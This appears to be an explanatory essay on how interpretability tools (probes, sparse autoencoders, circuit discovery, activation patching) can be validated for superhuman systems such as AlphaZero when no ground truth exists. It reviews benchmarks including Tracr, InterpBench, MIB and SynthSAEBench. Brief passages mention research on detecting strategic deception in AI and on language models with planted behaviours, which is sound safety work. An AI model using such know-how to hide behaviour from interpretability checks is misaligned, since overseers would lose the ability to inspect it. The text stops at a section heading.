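# Validating interpretability tools on superhuman tasks without ground truth

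## What would it mean for an interpretability tool to be right about a superhuman system?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network represents and how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers can inspect a network's parameters, but these are only numbers, so they have built tools to turn them into statements a person can understand, for example that an image classifier picks out birds by their beaks. The natural way to check such a statement is against an independently known right answer, or ground truth. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* points out that there is usually none for networks trained on real-world data; only simulated data come with something resembling it. The problem is worse for superhuman systems, meaning models that outperform the best human experts at their task, because those experts cannot reliably grade the output,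 let alone an explanation of it.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) discusses a chess position in which White's queen and rooks bear down on a weakened Black king. Most players would capture on h5 with the rook and press the attack. AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind trained entirely on games against itself, instead plays the queen to c1 to start a slow regrouping towards the other side of the board. The researchers had extracted a direction, which they call a concept vector, from the network's internal numbers, and they present this position as an example of the concept at work. The resulting claim is that AlphaZero chose the move because of this concept. Their best description of it is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", though they warn that any label oversimplifies.

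A grandmaster looking at the board has little basis for a judgment. The move goes against ordinary attacking principles, and the concept appears in no textbook, so there is no definition to compare the position with. Schut and colleagues gave grandmasters puzzles of this kind and graded their answers against AlphaZero's own choices.

"AlphaZero chose the move" also covers two processes, because engines of this type combine a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and produces a policy, or a probability for every legal move, and a value estimate, or a forecast of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then explores possible continuations, using the policy to choose which moves to explore and the value estimate to judge the resulting positions. Moves with a high prior probability or a good forecast receive more visits, and the engine plays the most visited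 move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how training connects the two parts in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. The policy learns to imitate the search's visit counts in self-play games, and the value estimate learns to predict how those games end. An explanation of a move may therefore concern the network's immediate preference or the search that overrode it, but most interpretability tools examine only the network.

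### Three kinds of ground truth

The explanation of the queen move could be judged against three kinds of ground truth. Task ground truth is the right answer to the problem the network is solving, which here is the best move. Mechanism ground truth is what the network actually computes on the way to its output. Concept ground truth is what a feature means, where a feature is a direction in the network's internal numbers that researchers take to stand for one property. Here, it would determine which positions contain the long regrouping manoeuvre.

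*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes between task and mechanism. The factors responsible for the correct label in the data may differ from those that influence the model's prediction, since the model may have learned a spurious correlation.

Knowing the correct answer to a problem does not necessarily explain why a network failed to choose it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a position in which White can checkmate immediately by taking on h7 with the queen. Under the rules of chess, no move is better, yet Leela's network gave the mate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The network might never have computed the mate, or it might have computed it and then discarded it, and comparing its output with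 the correct move cannot show which happened. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles consistent with the second explanation, in which the correct move ranks first at some intermediate stage of the computation but not in the final output.

A perfect score, like a failure, does not show which rule a system has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. The training strings were compatible with two rules, one that only counts opening and closing brackets and one that also requires correct nesting. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy. On new strings where the rules disagree, some networks' answers matched the counting rule, some matched the nesting rule, and a small group matched a cruder rule based on the first symbol.

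A compiled toy network is the reverse case. A researcher writes a short program, such as one that sorts a list, and translates it directly into a network's weights. She therefore knows the network's exact mechanism, but an ordinary program can already do the task.

Concept ground truth can exist without either of the others. Lin and colleagues wrote chess rules to test their readings of individual features in Leela. One feature fires on the squares of the opponent's knights, with 100% precision and 100% recall in their sample. They read another as a check that forces the loss of a rook or queen. Its precision was 71.5% and its recall 11.6%, so most of the squares where it fired met the rule, but it missed most of the squares that met it. They attribute such low recall to several narrower features sharing what the rule treats as one concept. That may well be right, but recall would also be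 low if their reading were too broad. The rule tests only which squares the feature fires on. Whether Leela uses the feature to choose a move is a question about mechanism. Nobody has been able to write a rule for the concept behind AlphaZero's queen move.

Evaluations often mix these questions. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) observes that a match with external annotations confirms an explanation only if we assume that the model already tracks the world. Suppose a model reads X-rays, and a tool highlights a region as the one the model relied on. The region matches the fracture that a radiologist had marked. If the model actually relied on a hospital's stamp in the corner, the tool's explanation is unfaithful despite the match, and a faithful explanation would look wrong because it would highlight the stamp.

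### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. The distinction comes from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes from it that a check on an explanation counts only if it could refute the explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that each way of measuring faithfulness assumes a particular reading of what an explanation claims, so two reasonable measures can give different results for the same explanation.

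A person's approval of an explanation directly measures how plausible it seems. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's sense of understanding with the correctness of the explanations they saw. In the study, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. The class depended on a peak or valley at one place in the curve, which a heatmap was supposed to highlight. The highlighted region was exactly right for some participants and overlapped the true one by 85%, 70% or 55% for others. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it. Those with the worst heatmaps averaged 52.5% correct, where guessing gives 50%, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Participants with fully correct heatmaps averaged 69%, and 59% of them agreed. The participants were not experts, and the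 task was deliberately abstract so that neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition could help. This is a limitation for most purposes, but an expert judging a move beyond her own understanding is in a similar position.

*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reports that earlier studies applied two popular families of interpretability tools to untrained networks with random weights. Both families produced plausible interpretations, although the networks had learned nothing.

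On ordinary tasks, an expert's approval of an explanation is some evidence that it is correct. A radiologist knows independently what a fracture looks like and may notice that the stated reason does not support the diagnosis. On a superhuman task, experts lack that independent knowledge, so both their approval and their disapproval are weaker evidence. If a grandmaster finds the reason for a queen move odd, the reason may be wrong, or it may correctly describe an idea that people lack. Explanations in words are also biased towards the familiar. Schut and colleagues note that they will resemble existing concepts, because words attach to ideas that people already have.

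In the Leela study, three players with Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength) ranging from above 1000 to above 2100 scored how consistent the positions activating each feature looked. One family of extracted features averaged 4.15 out of 5, against 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. This is decent evidence that club players can understand the features, but a feature for something no club player recognises would presumably score badly even if it were real. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) recommends blinded expert review with negative controls, which are random or weak findings mixed in with the real ones. Blinding guards against suggestion, but reviewers would still lack the same knowledge.

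### The tools

Neural networks compute in stages called layers. For a given input, each layer produces a vector of numbers called its activations. The tools below all read or alter these vectors.

A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a labelled property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might label a few thousand chess positions by whether White's king is in check, then fit weights *w* so that *w·z* is high when the activations *z* come from a position with a check and low otherwise. If this works on new positions, the activations contain the information in a form the probe can read. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. Probes can find only properties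 that someone already knows how to label, and the network may not use the information they find.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the activations of the first from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) explains this constraint by noting that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or image contains few. *Chessformer* (2026) applied a close relative, a transcoder, which learns to reproduce what part of a network does to its input. Many of the resulting features matched forks (one piece attacking two) and pins (a piece that cannot move without exposing another), and fired most strongly on the squares involved. The features have no names until people look at the boards and supply labels such as "fork".

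Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a network's computation matters. The researcher runs the network on a chess position, then on an altered copy, for instance with one pawn removed so that the best move changes. She copies the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run and lets the original run finish. If the probability of the original best move drops sharply, the network's choice of that move depended on information in those activations.

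Researchers can test an interpretation by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes as the interpretation predicts. Lin and colleagues replace the activations *h* with *h + α·a·W*, where *W* is the feature's direction, *a* is how strongly the feature was active and *α* is a number the researcher picks. Setting *α* to −1 cancels the feature's contribution. If the feature represents a threat of mate, this should make the mating move less likely. Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela away from what they interpreted as a preference for safe play, and recovered the solution in 71.7% of the puzzles where it had appeared and then disappeared.

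The logit lens feeds an intermediate layer's activations directly into the network's final output stage, skipping the remaining layers. (A logit is an output's raw score before conversion to a probability.) In one mate-in-two puzzle, the lens showed Leela's early layers favouring greedy captures, layer 9 a forcing check, layer 12 a quiet rook move, and only the final output the winning knight sacrifice. The output stage never normally receives intermediate activations, so it might garble them. Sandmann and colleagues therefore entered the layer-by-layer policies in a tournament against each other. Playing strength rose from 351 Elo at the input to 2268 for the full network, which garbled readings would be unlikely to produce. However, this does not prove that the network at layer 9 was in any useful sense about to give check.

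### The argument from transfer

Since nobody can check these tools on the hard cases, most validation relies on easier ones. The reasoning is that a tool gives right answers on networks where the answer is known, and the superhuman network resembles those networks in the respects that matter to the tool, so the tool gives right answers there too. Sanchez and Yu use this inference in their scheme for grading interpretation methods. They ask that a method recover known ground truth in realistic controlled settings before anyone relies on it in open-ended ones.

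The weak premise is that the superhuman case resembles the known cases. Sanchez and Yu themselves quote Henri Poincaré's remark that "the new case will never be identical with the former". This is true of all prediction and usually harmless, but it matters more here because the known cases are not a random sample. Researchers know the answer in them because the network is small, somebody built the mechanism in by hand, or the concept already had a name. Any of those properties might explain why the tool succeeded, and the superhuman case may lack all of them. There is also no settled list of which similarities matter. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that even among language models with the same planted behaviour, how well tools reveal it depends strongly on the training method.

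Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector of strategic deception requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field currently lacks them.

When a method is tested on cases with known answers, failure is stronger evidence about how it will perform on harder problems than success is. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine widely used explanation methods on synthetic data where the importance of each input component was known by design, and found significant limitations. A method that fails such a test is suspect on harder problems, unless the artificial setting caused the failure. Passing only means that the test didn't expose a problem. The obvious way to support the premise that accuracy carries over to unknown cases is to vary the known cases along the dimensions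 of concern, such as network size or task difficulty, and check whether accuracy holds. This can show a trend towards the unknown cases, but it can't measure accuracy on them.

### Judging a tool by its predictions

Some researchers would not require an interpretation to identify the model's mechanism. Li and colleagues defend an instrumentalist position, borrowed from the philosophy of science, that an interpretation is good if it predicts what the model will do on untried inputs, whether or not the structures it describes cause the behavior. Their bracket experiment partly supports this position. Using only strings like those in training, they searched for attention heads (components that move information between positions in the input) whose activity tracked nesting violations. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. But when the researchers disabled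 the heads, they found that some had been suppressing the rule. The presence of the heads therefore predicted rule-following even though the natural causal explanation, that the heads produced it, was false.

This standard is attractive for superhuman systems because we can test a prediction about AlphaZero's next move just by running AlphaZero, without knowing the best move or the true mechanism. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also argue that interpretability claims should be predictive, falsifiable and reproducible.

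Whether prediction is enough depends on what the interpretation is for. Li and colleagues found their correlation across hundreds of networks trained for the purpose, but no such set of AlphaZero networks exists. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour also needs to know the causes, since strengthening a head that suppresses the nesting rule would have the opposite effect to the one its activity suggests. People can also predict a system's decisions without understanding them. Of the 23 participants in the heatmap experiment who had fully correct explanations and predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions, only 12 could name the pattern it used; nine named a wrong one and two named none. Even a theory that predicted all of AlphaZero's queen manoeuvres would not show whether they were good chess.

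## Do the tools recover circuits that were built in on purpose?

Building a known mechanism into a network lets researchers check directly whether a tool finds it. Most of the tools tested this way are circuit discovery methods. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular computation. These methods take a network and a task and return a list of connections, which researchers compare with the connections in the built-in circuit.

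The test networks are transformers, the design used in language models and in the Leela network discussed above. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each position in its input, such as each word of a sentence or each square of a chessboard. Attention heads move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. Every component reads these vectors and adds its result to them, so any later component can use it.

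### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler that converts a short program directly into a transformer's weights, without any training. The program has to be in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. Their main example computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

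- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks a position 1 if it holds an "x" and 0 otherwise.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over the selected positions.

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph showing which variables depend on which.
2. It works out the values each variable can take, which for `is_x` are 0 and 1.
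3. It translates each operation into a component. The comparison with "x" becomes an MLP. The selecting and averaging become one attention head, with weights that make it attend almost equally to the selected positions and hardly at all to the rest.
4. It assigns the components to layers, placing the MLP before the head that needs its output.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the position vectors, which no other variable may use.
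6. It writes out the weight matrices.

On the string "xacx", the MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 to `is_x` across the four positions, and the attention head then writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to `frac_prevs`. Each position's vector has 14 entries, which are these two and twelve that encode the input. A person who knows the labels can therefore read the computation directly from the activations.

Trained networks appear to pack many features into overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, whereas a compiled network keeps every variable separate and most of its weights are zero. A tool might succeed on a compiled network only because of this simpler structure. Lindner and colleagues therefore advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

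They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a compression of the position vectors. The fraction program still worked when the vectors were reduced from 14 dimensions to 6. With a sorting program, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 is a match. The original stored each item's destination as a set of on/off entries, one per possible place, while the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number. The program's annotations therefore no longer described exactly how the network sorted.

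### Training a network to follow a program

Another approach is to train the network on its usual task and, at the same time, to have a chosen internal structure. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) called their version interchange intervention training in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The researcher begins with a high-level causal model, such as the program above, which specifies some variables and how each depends on the others. She assigns each variable to a part of the network. She then runs both the program and the network on a "base" input, but sets one variable, and the matching part of the network, to the values they take on a different "source" input. Training pushes the network's output after the swap towards the program's. The swap in the network is activation patching, with the program supplying the expected result.

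Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which a network should output "true" only when both of its inputs, *p* and *q*, are true. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, it computes

*h₁* = 0.45*p* + 0.05*q* and *h₂* = 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*,

and answers "true" if *h₁* + *h₂* is greater than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. The researcher wants *h₁* to stand for *p* and *h₂* for *q*. Suppose the base input has only *q* true and the source has only *p* true. Moving *h₁* from the source into the base run should make the network act as though both were true. But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it answers "false". There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, and the network gives the predicted answer in 26 of the 32 cases, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. One training update on a failed swap raised this to 100%.

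This method leaves a gap, because it never intervenes on parts of the network that have no assigned variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, found that such parts often end up influencing the output, so the intended circuit isn't the whole mechanism. Their strict version adds a penalty for this. Write *H* for the program, *N* for the network, *b* and *s* for the base and source inputs, and *y* for the correct answer on *b*. *V* is a variable, Π(*V*) is the part of the network assigned to it, and *U* is a part with no assignment. The training loss has three terms, each using a standard measure of error, *L*:

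- **Interchange:** *L*(swap(*H*, *b*, *s*, *V*), swap(*N*, *b*, *s*, Π(*V*))) is large when a swap affects the network differently from the program.
- **Strictness:** *L*(*y*, swap(*N*, *b*, *s*, *U*)) is large when swapping an unassigned part moves the answer away from the correct one.
- **Behaviour:** *L*(*y*, *N*(*b*)) is large when the network gets the task wrong without any swap.

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers. Most implement programs compiled with Tracr, for tasks such as removing repeated items from a sequence or detecting spam keywords. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until every swap, inside or outside the circuit, had the intended effect on validation data.

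### Scoring the answer

Suppose the true circuit has 4 connections and a tool returns 5, of which 3 are right. The tool's precision, the share of returned connections that belong to the circuit, is 3/5 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of the circuit's connections that it returned, is 3/4 = 0.75.

Both numbers depend on how many connections the tool returns. Most methods give every connection a score and the user chooses the cut-off, so benchmarks often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Random scoring gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

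AUROC can be close to 1 even when precision is much lower. If the network in the example has 100 connections and the tool ranks the four true ones 1st, 2nd, 4th and 10th, the top five contain three true connections, as before. There are 4 × 96 = 384 pairs of one true and one false connection, and the tool puts 7 of them in the wrong order. Its AUROC is therefore 0.98, although two of its top five connections are false.

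### How the methods scored

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods. ACDC works backwards from the output, removing one connection at a time and leaving it out if the output barely changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effect of every connection at once from the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages gradients taken at several points for a more accurate estimate. The other two methods are versions of subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network it can switch off while preserving the network's behaviour. One version switches off components and the other switches off connections.

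ACDC and EAP-IG performed best, with no statistically significant difference between them (*p* ≈ 0.10), and EAP performed worst. ACDC clearly outperformed the component version of subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), although the two were about equal in an earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reran all five methods on 16 networks with known circuits, 15 of them from InterpBench. For precision and recall, it limited each method to at most the number of connections in the true circuit. The last column is explained below.

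| Method | AUROC (median) | Precision (median) | Recall (median) | Distance from full model's behaviour (mean, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

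ACDC and EAP-IG again score highest, but the ranking depends on the scoring rule. When Tan and colleagues computed AUROC from ten fixed circuit sizes instead of every possible cut-off, EAP-IG had the highest median and ACDC fell behind two new methods. One of these is a neural network trained on 25 cases with known circuits and applied to the 16 cases it had not seen. Its median AUROC was 0.946, but its precision was only 0.534 and its recall 0.462.

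These figures support using the methods to draw up a shortlist, but not trusting the exact list a method returns, because even the best ones typically missed about 40% of the true circuit.

### Scores for networks with no known circuit

AUROC, precision and recall all require the true circuit, which nobody has for an ordinary trained model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore score circuits in such models by how well they preserve behaviour. They replace everything outside the proposed circuit with activations from a contrasting input, then measure *m*, how strongly the model still prefers the correct answer to the one the contrasting input calls for. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* is

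*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone shows the same preference as the full network. Circuit–model distance, the last column of the table, is the average gap between *f* and 1 over a range of circuit sizes. A companion score, the circuit performance ratio, averages *f* itself and so rewards circuits that perform the task strongly.

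Researchers could also compute such scores for a superhuman system, so it matters whether a better score means a more accurate circuit. The table gives reason to doubt this, because the connection version of subnetwork probing preserved behaviour far better than EAP did (0.047 against 0.168) but found fewer of the true connections. This can happen because other parts of a network can produce the right output in the artificial conditions of the test.

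MIB includes one network with a known circuit alongside four ordinary language models. The known circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the name that appeared only once. A version of EAP-IG did best on this circuit, with an AUROC of 0.81, while a different version did best on average across the ordinary models. Measuring the effect of every connection exactly, by patching each in turn, scored 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than random scores at 0.44. Yet on the same task in GPT-2, an early language model, this method had the best circuit–model distance of any method, 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit, so nobody can tell whether the method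 worked there.

Recent progress has mostly been on the scores that don't require a known circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition built on MIB. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and raised the performance ratio on GPT-2's sentence task to 2.43, from 1.85 for standard EAP-IG. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. A third scored entire paths through the network and reached a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2, but 0.57 on the same task in the language model Qwen-2.5, where random circuits get 0.72. The results include no scores on the known circuit for the new entries, so the new methods may be better at finding circuits or only better at preserving behaviour.

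### Is the answer key right?

All of these comparisons assume that the network uses the circuit its builders intended. Gupta and colleagues checked this by disabling parts outside the circuit in several ways. Swapping in activations from other inputs had almost no effect, which is expected because the networks were trained on such swaps. But in the network that compares the frequency of opening and closing brackets, setting the activations of a typical component outside the circuit to zero changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable because it puts a network in states it never normally enters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also reports that zeroing and swapping gave completely different results for the same neurons.

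The result for the fraction program is harder to dismiss. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside its circuit with their average activations at once, none of the network's answers were within 0.05 of the right value, the threshold for counting as correct. With a tolerance of 0.25, 84% were correct. Disrupting so many components together is also unnatural, but the original strictness penalty tested only one outside component at a time, so it couldn't rule out joint effects. For later networks, the researchers swapped a random half of the outside components together, partly to stop some from acting as backups for others.

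Even a network that passes every swap may not have a unique mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that, in small networks, several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour perfectly, and several different algorithms could reach an interchange accuracy of 100%. A benchmark might therefore mark a tool down for returning a valid description that its builders hadn't thought of. InterpBench's labels also go no finer than whole attention heads, so they don't show how a head does its part of the work.

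### Are the test networks natural?

Strict training produces more ordinary-looking weights than compilation does. For the fraction task, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one layer with that of a normally trained network. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. They also used ACDC to prune networks to varying degrees and compared how their accuracy changed. The correlation with normal networks was 0.80 for the strictly trained networks and 0.57 for the compiled ones.

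Similar weights don't guarantee similar computations, however. Gupta and colleagues also found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Such small gradients would put a method like EAP at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to how it performs on normal networks.

If researchers let a network learn freely, they can't be sure which algorithm it learned, but forcing an algorithm on it may also change the network in other ways. Forcing is also difficult. When Tan and colleagues applied strict training to 30 more programs, 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. They also set aside 48 of InterpBench's 86 networks because their circuits duplicated those of 8 others, so the benchmark has far fewer distinct circuits than networks.

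The tasks are also tiny. Each network runs a single algorithm, and the largest in Tan and colleagues' test set had 1,520 connections. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders because their networks have too few features; researchers use synthetic feature data for that. More fundamentally, someone has to write the program each network runs, and no one can write down how AlphaZero evaluates a position. This approach therefore can't produce a test network that matches superhuman systems like AlphaZero.

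### When failing an easy test matters

The usual reply is that an easy test can still rule methods out. Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis" and argue that methods that can't recover accurate circuits in its networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models.

Some invented numbers show how much more a failure can change the probability that a method works than a pass does. Suppose half of all methods would work on a superhuman network, and that the easy test passes 95% of those and 60% of the rest. A pass then raises the probability that a method works from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. But if quirks of the artificial networks cause more of the good methods to fail, so that only 70% of them pass, a failure lowers the probability only to 43% and a pass raises it only to 54%.

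The reply therefore holds when the test is easier in every respect that matters to the method and the answer key is correct. EAP was the worst of the five methods in 2024, and someone applying the worst-case argument strictly would have abandoned it. But small gradients plausibly explain that result. EAP came close to the leading methods on Tan and colleagues' largely different selection of networks, and in MIB it was competitive on ordinary language models, at least by the behavioural scores.

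Comparing methods that work differently helps show whether a failure comes from the method or the test. If one method recovers the circuit and another doesn't, the circuit could be found, though a quirk of the training may still have caused the second method to fail. The incomplete recall in the table is more worrying because it affects every method, including ACDC, which removes connections and observes the result instead of relying on gradients. Unless the answer keys are badly wrong, this is a good reason to doubt any claim to have found the complete circuit behind a superhuman system's move.

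## Do high scores show that sparse autoencoders have found real features?

The networks with built-in circuits contain too few features to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so researchers have had to validate SAEs separately. An SAE needs no labels, so it could in principle find a concept that no person has thought of, which makes it attractive for studying superhuman systems. Researchers mostly judge whether an SAE has found real features by using proxy metrics, which are scores they can compute without knowing the network's true features.

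### What an SAE learns to do

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of weights *z₁*, …, *zₘ*, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from *m* learned directions *d₁*, …, *dₘ*:

*x̂* = *z₁d₁* + *z₂d₂* + … + *zₘdₘ* + *b*,

where *b* is a constant. A weight and its direction together form a latent, which may or may not match a feature of the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average over many inputs of

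‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*z₁*| + |*z₂*| + … + |*zₘ*|).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active latents, scaled by *λ*. Newer designs limit activity in other ways. TopK keeps only the *k* largest weights for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU sets weights below a learned threshold to zero. Matryoshka SAEs also require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest.

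Five scores are common in evaluations:

- Explained variance is 1 − E‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / E‖*x* − E[*x*]‖², where E is the average over inputs. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average vector.
- Sparsity, or L0, is the average number of active latents per input.
- Sparse probing measures how well a linear probe can detect a known concept, such as a text's language, from only one or a few latents. The evaluator picks the latents that differ most between examples with and without the concept.
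- For an automated interpretability score, one language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict which other texts activate it.
- Causal editing tests whether changing latents alters one fact and leaves related facts alone. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

None of these scores compares the latents with the network's own features. They also support claims of different strength. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an intervention is needed to show that a network uses a feature. Causal editing is the only one of these five scores that involves an intervention.

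An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without recovering the network's true features. For example, suppose a network represents two properties along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in the training data they always occur together with equal strength *a*. Every activation is then (*a*, *a*), so an SAE can reconstruct them all using a single latent along (0.71, 0.71), with weight 1.41*a*. Its explained variance is 1, but the latent's cosine similarity with each true feature is only 0.71, where 1 means the same direction.

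The correct solution, with one latent for each property, also rebuilds everything. But its weights add up to 2*a*, a larger penalty than the merged latent incurs, so training favours the merged latent. The merged latent fails when an input has only the first property, (1, 0). If the encoder measures how far the input points along the merged direction, the SAE rebuilds it as (0.5, 0.5), as though both properties were half present. Two properties that never separate could reasonably be called one feature, unless later layers of the network read the two directions separately. In that case, the merged latent misrepresents the mechanism even when both properties are present.

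### Data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs could recover known features from artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features and built each activation from about 20 of them. To match the data, they gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. In the first experiment, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them, and the other SAEs had learned different ways to reconstruct the same activations.

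In the second experiment, the most common features fired up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real networks. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. This is partly because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without the rest. A chess idea that matters in one position out of 100,000 would contribute almost nothing to explained variance, however important it was in that position.

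These features fire independently, which is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can fire only when its parent, "dog", does. Features with the same parent never fire together, while others tend to. The benchmark measures recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. F1 measures whether a latent fires at the right times, and combines its precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

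The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974, so the features could be detected more accurately than the SAEs detected them. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance, but both recovery scores fell. The added overlap between directions apparently gave them more ways to fit the activations with wrong latents. Making the features more correlated also raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as expected from the merged latent example.

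When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on this benchmark, Matryoshka had the worst recovery instead of the best. They used their own training settings and scored each true feature by its most similar latent, without requiring one-to-one pairs. Either difference could explain the reversal, so a recovery figure for "Matryoshka SAEs" is hard to interpret without the training settings and the scoring rule.

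Like InterpBench, this benchmark is an easy test because its features are linear directions by construction, as SAEs assume, so failing it is more informative than passing it. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, by one of the benchmark's creators, describes leaving Anthropic's AI model Claude to improve the SAEs overnight. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95, then reached 0.97 within another day, matching the supervised probes. In the discussion of the post, the author suspects that many of these gains come from over-optimising for one synthetic model, and plans to test the new SAEs on a range of others. Until someone shows that the gains carry over to other models, a high score for recovering known features may be just another proxy for finding real ones.

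### Controls that cannot have learned anything

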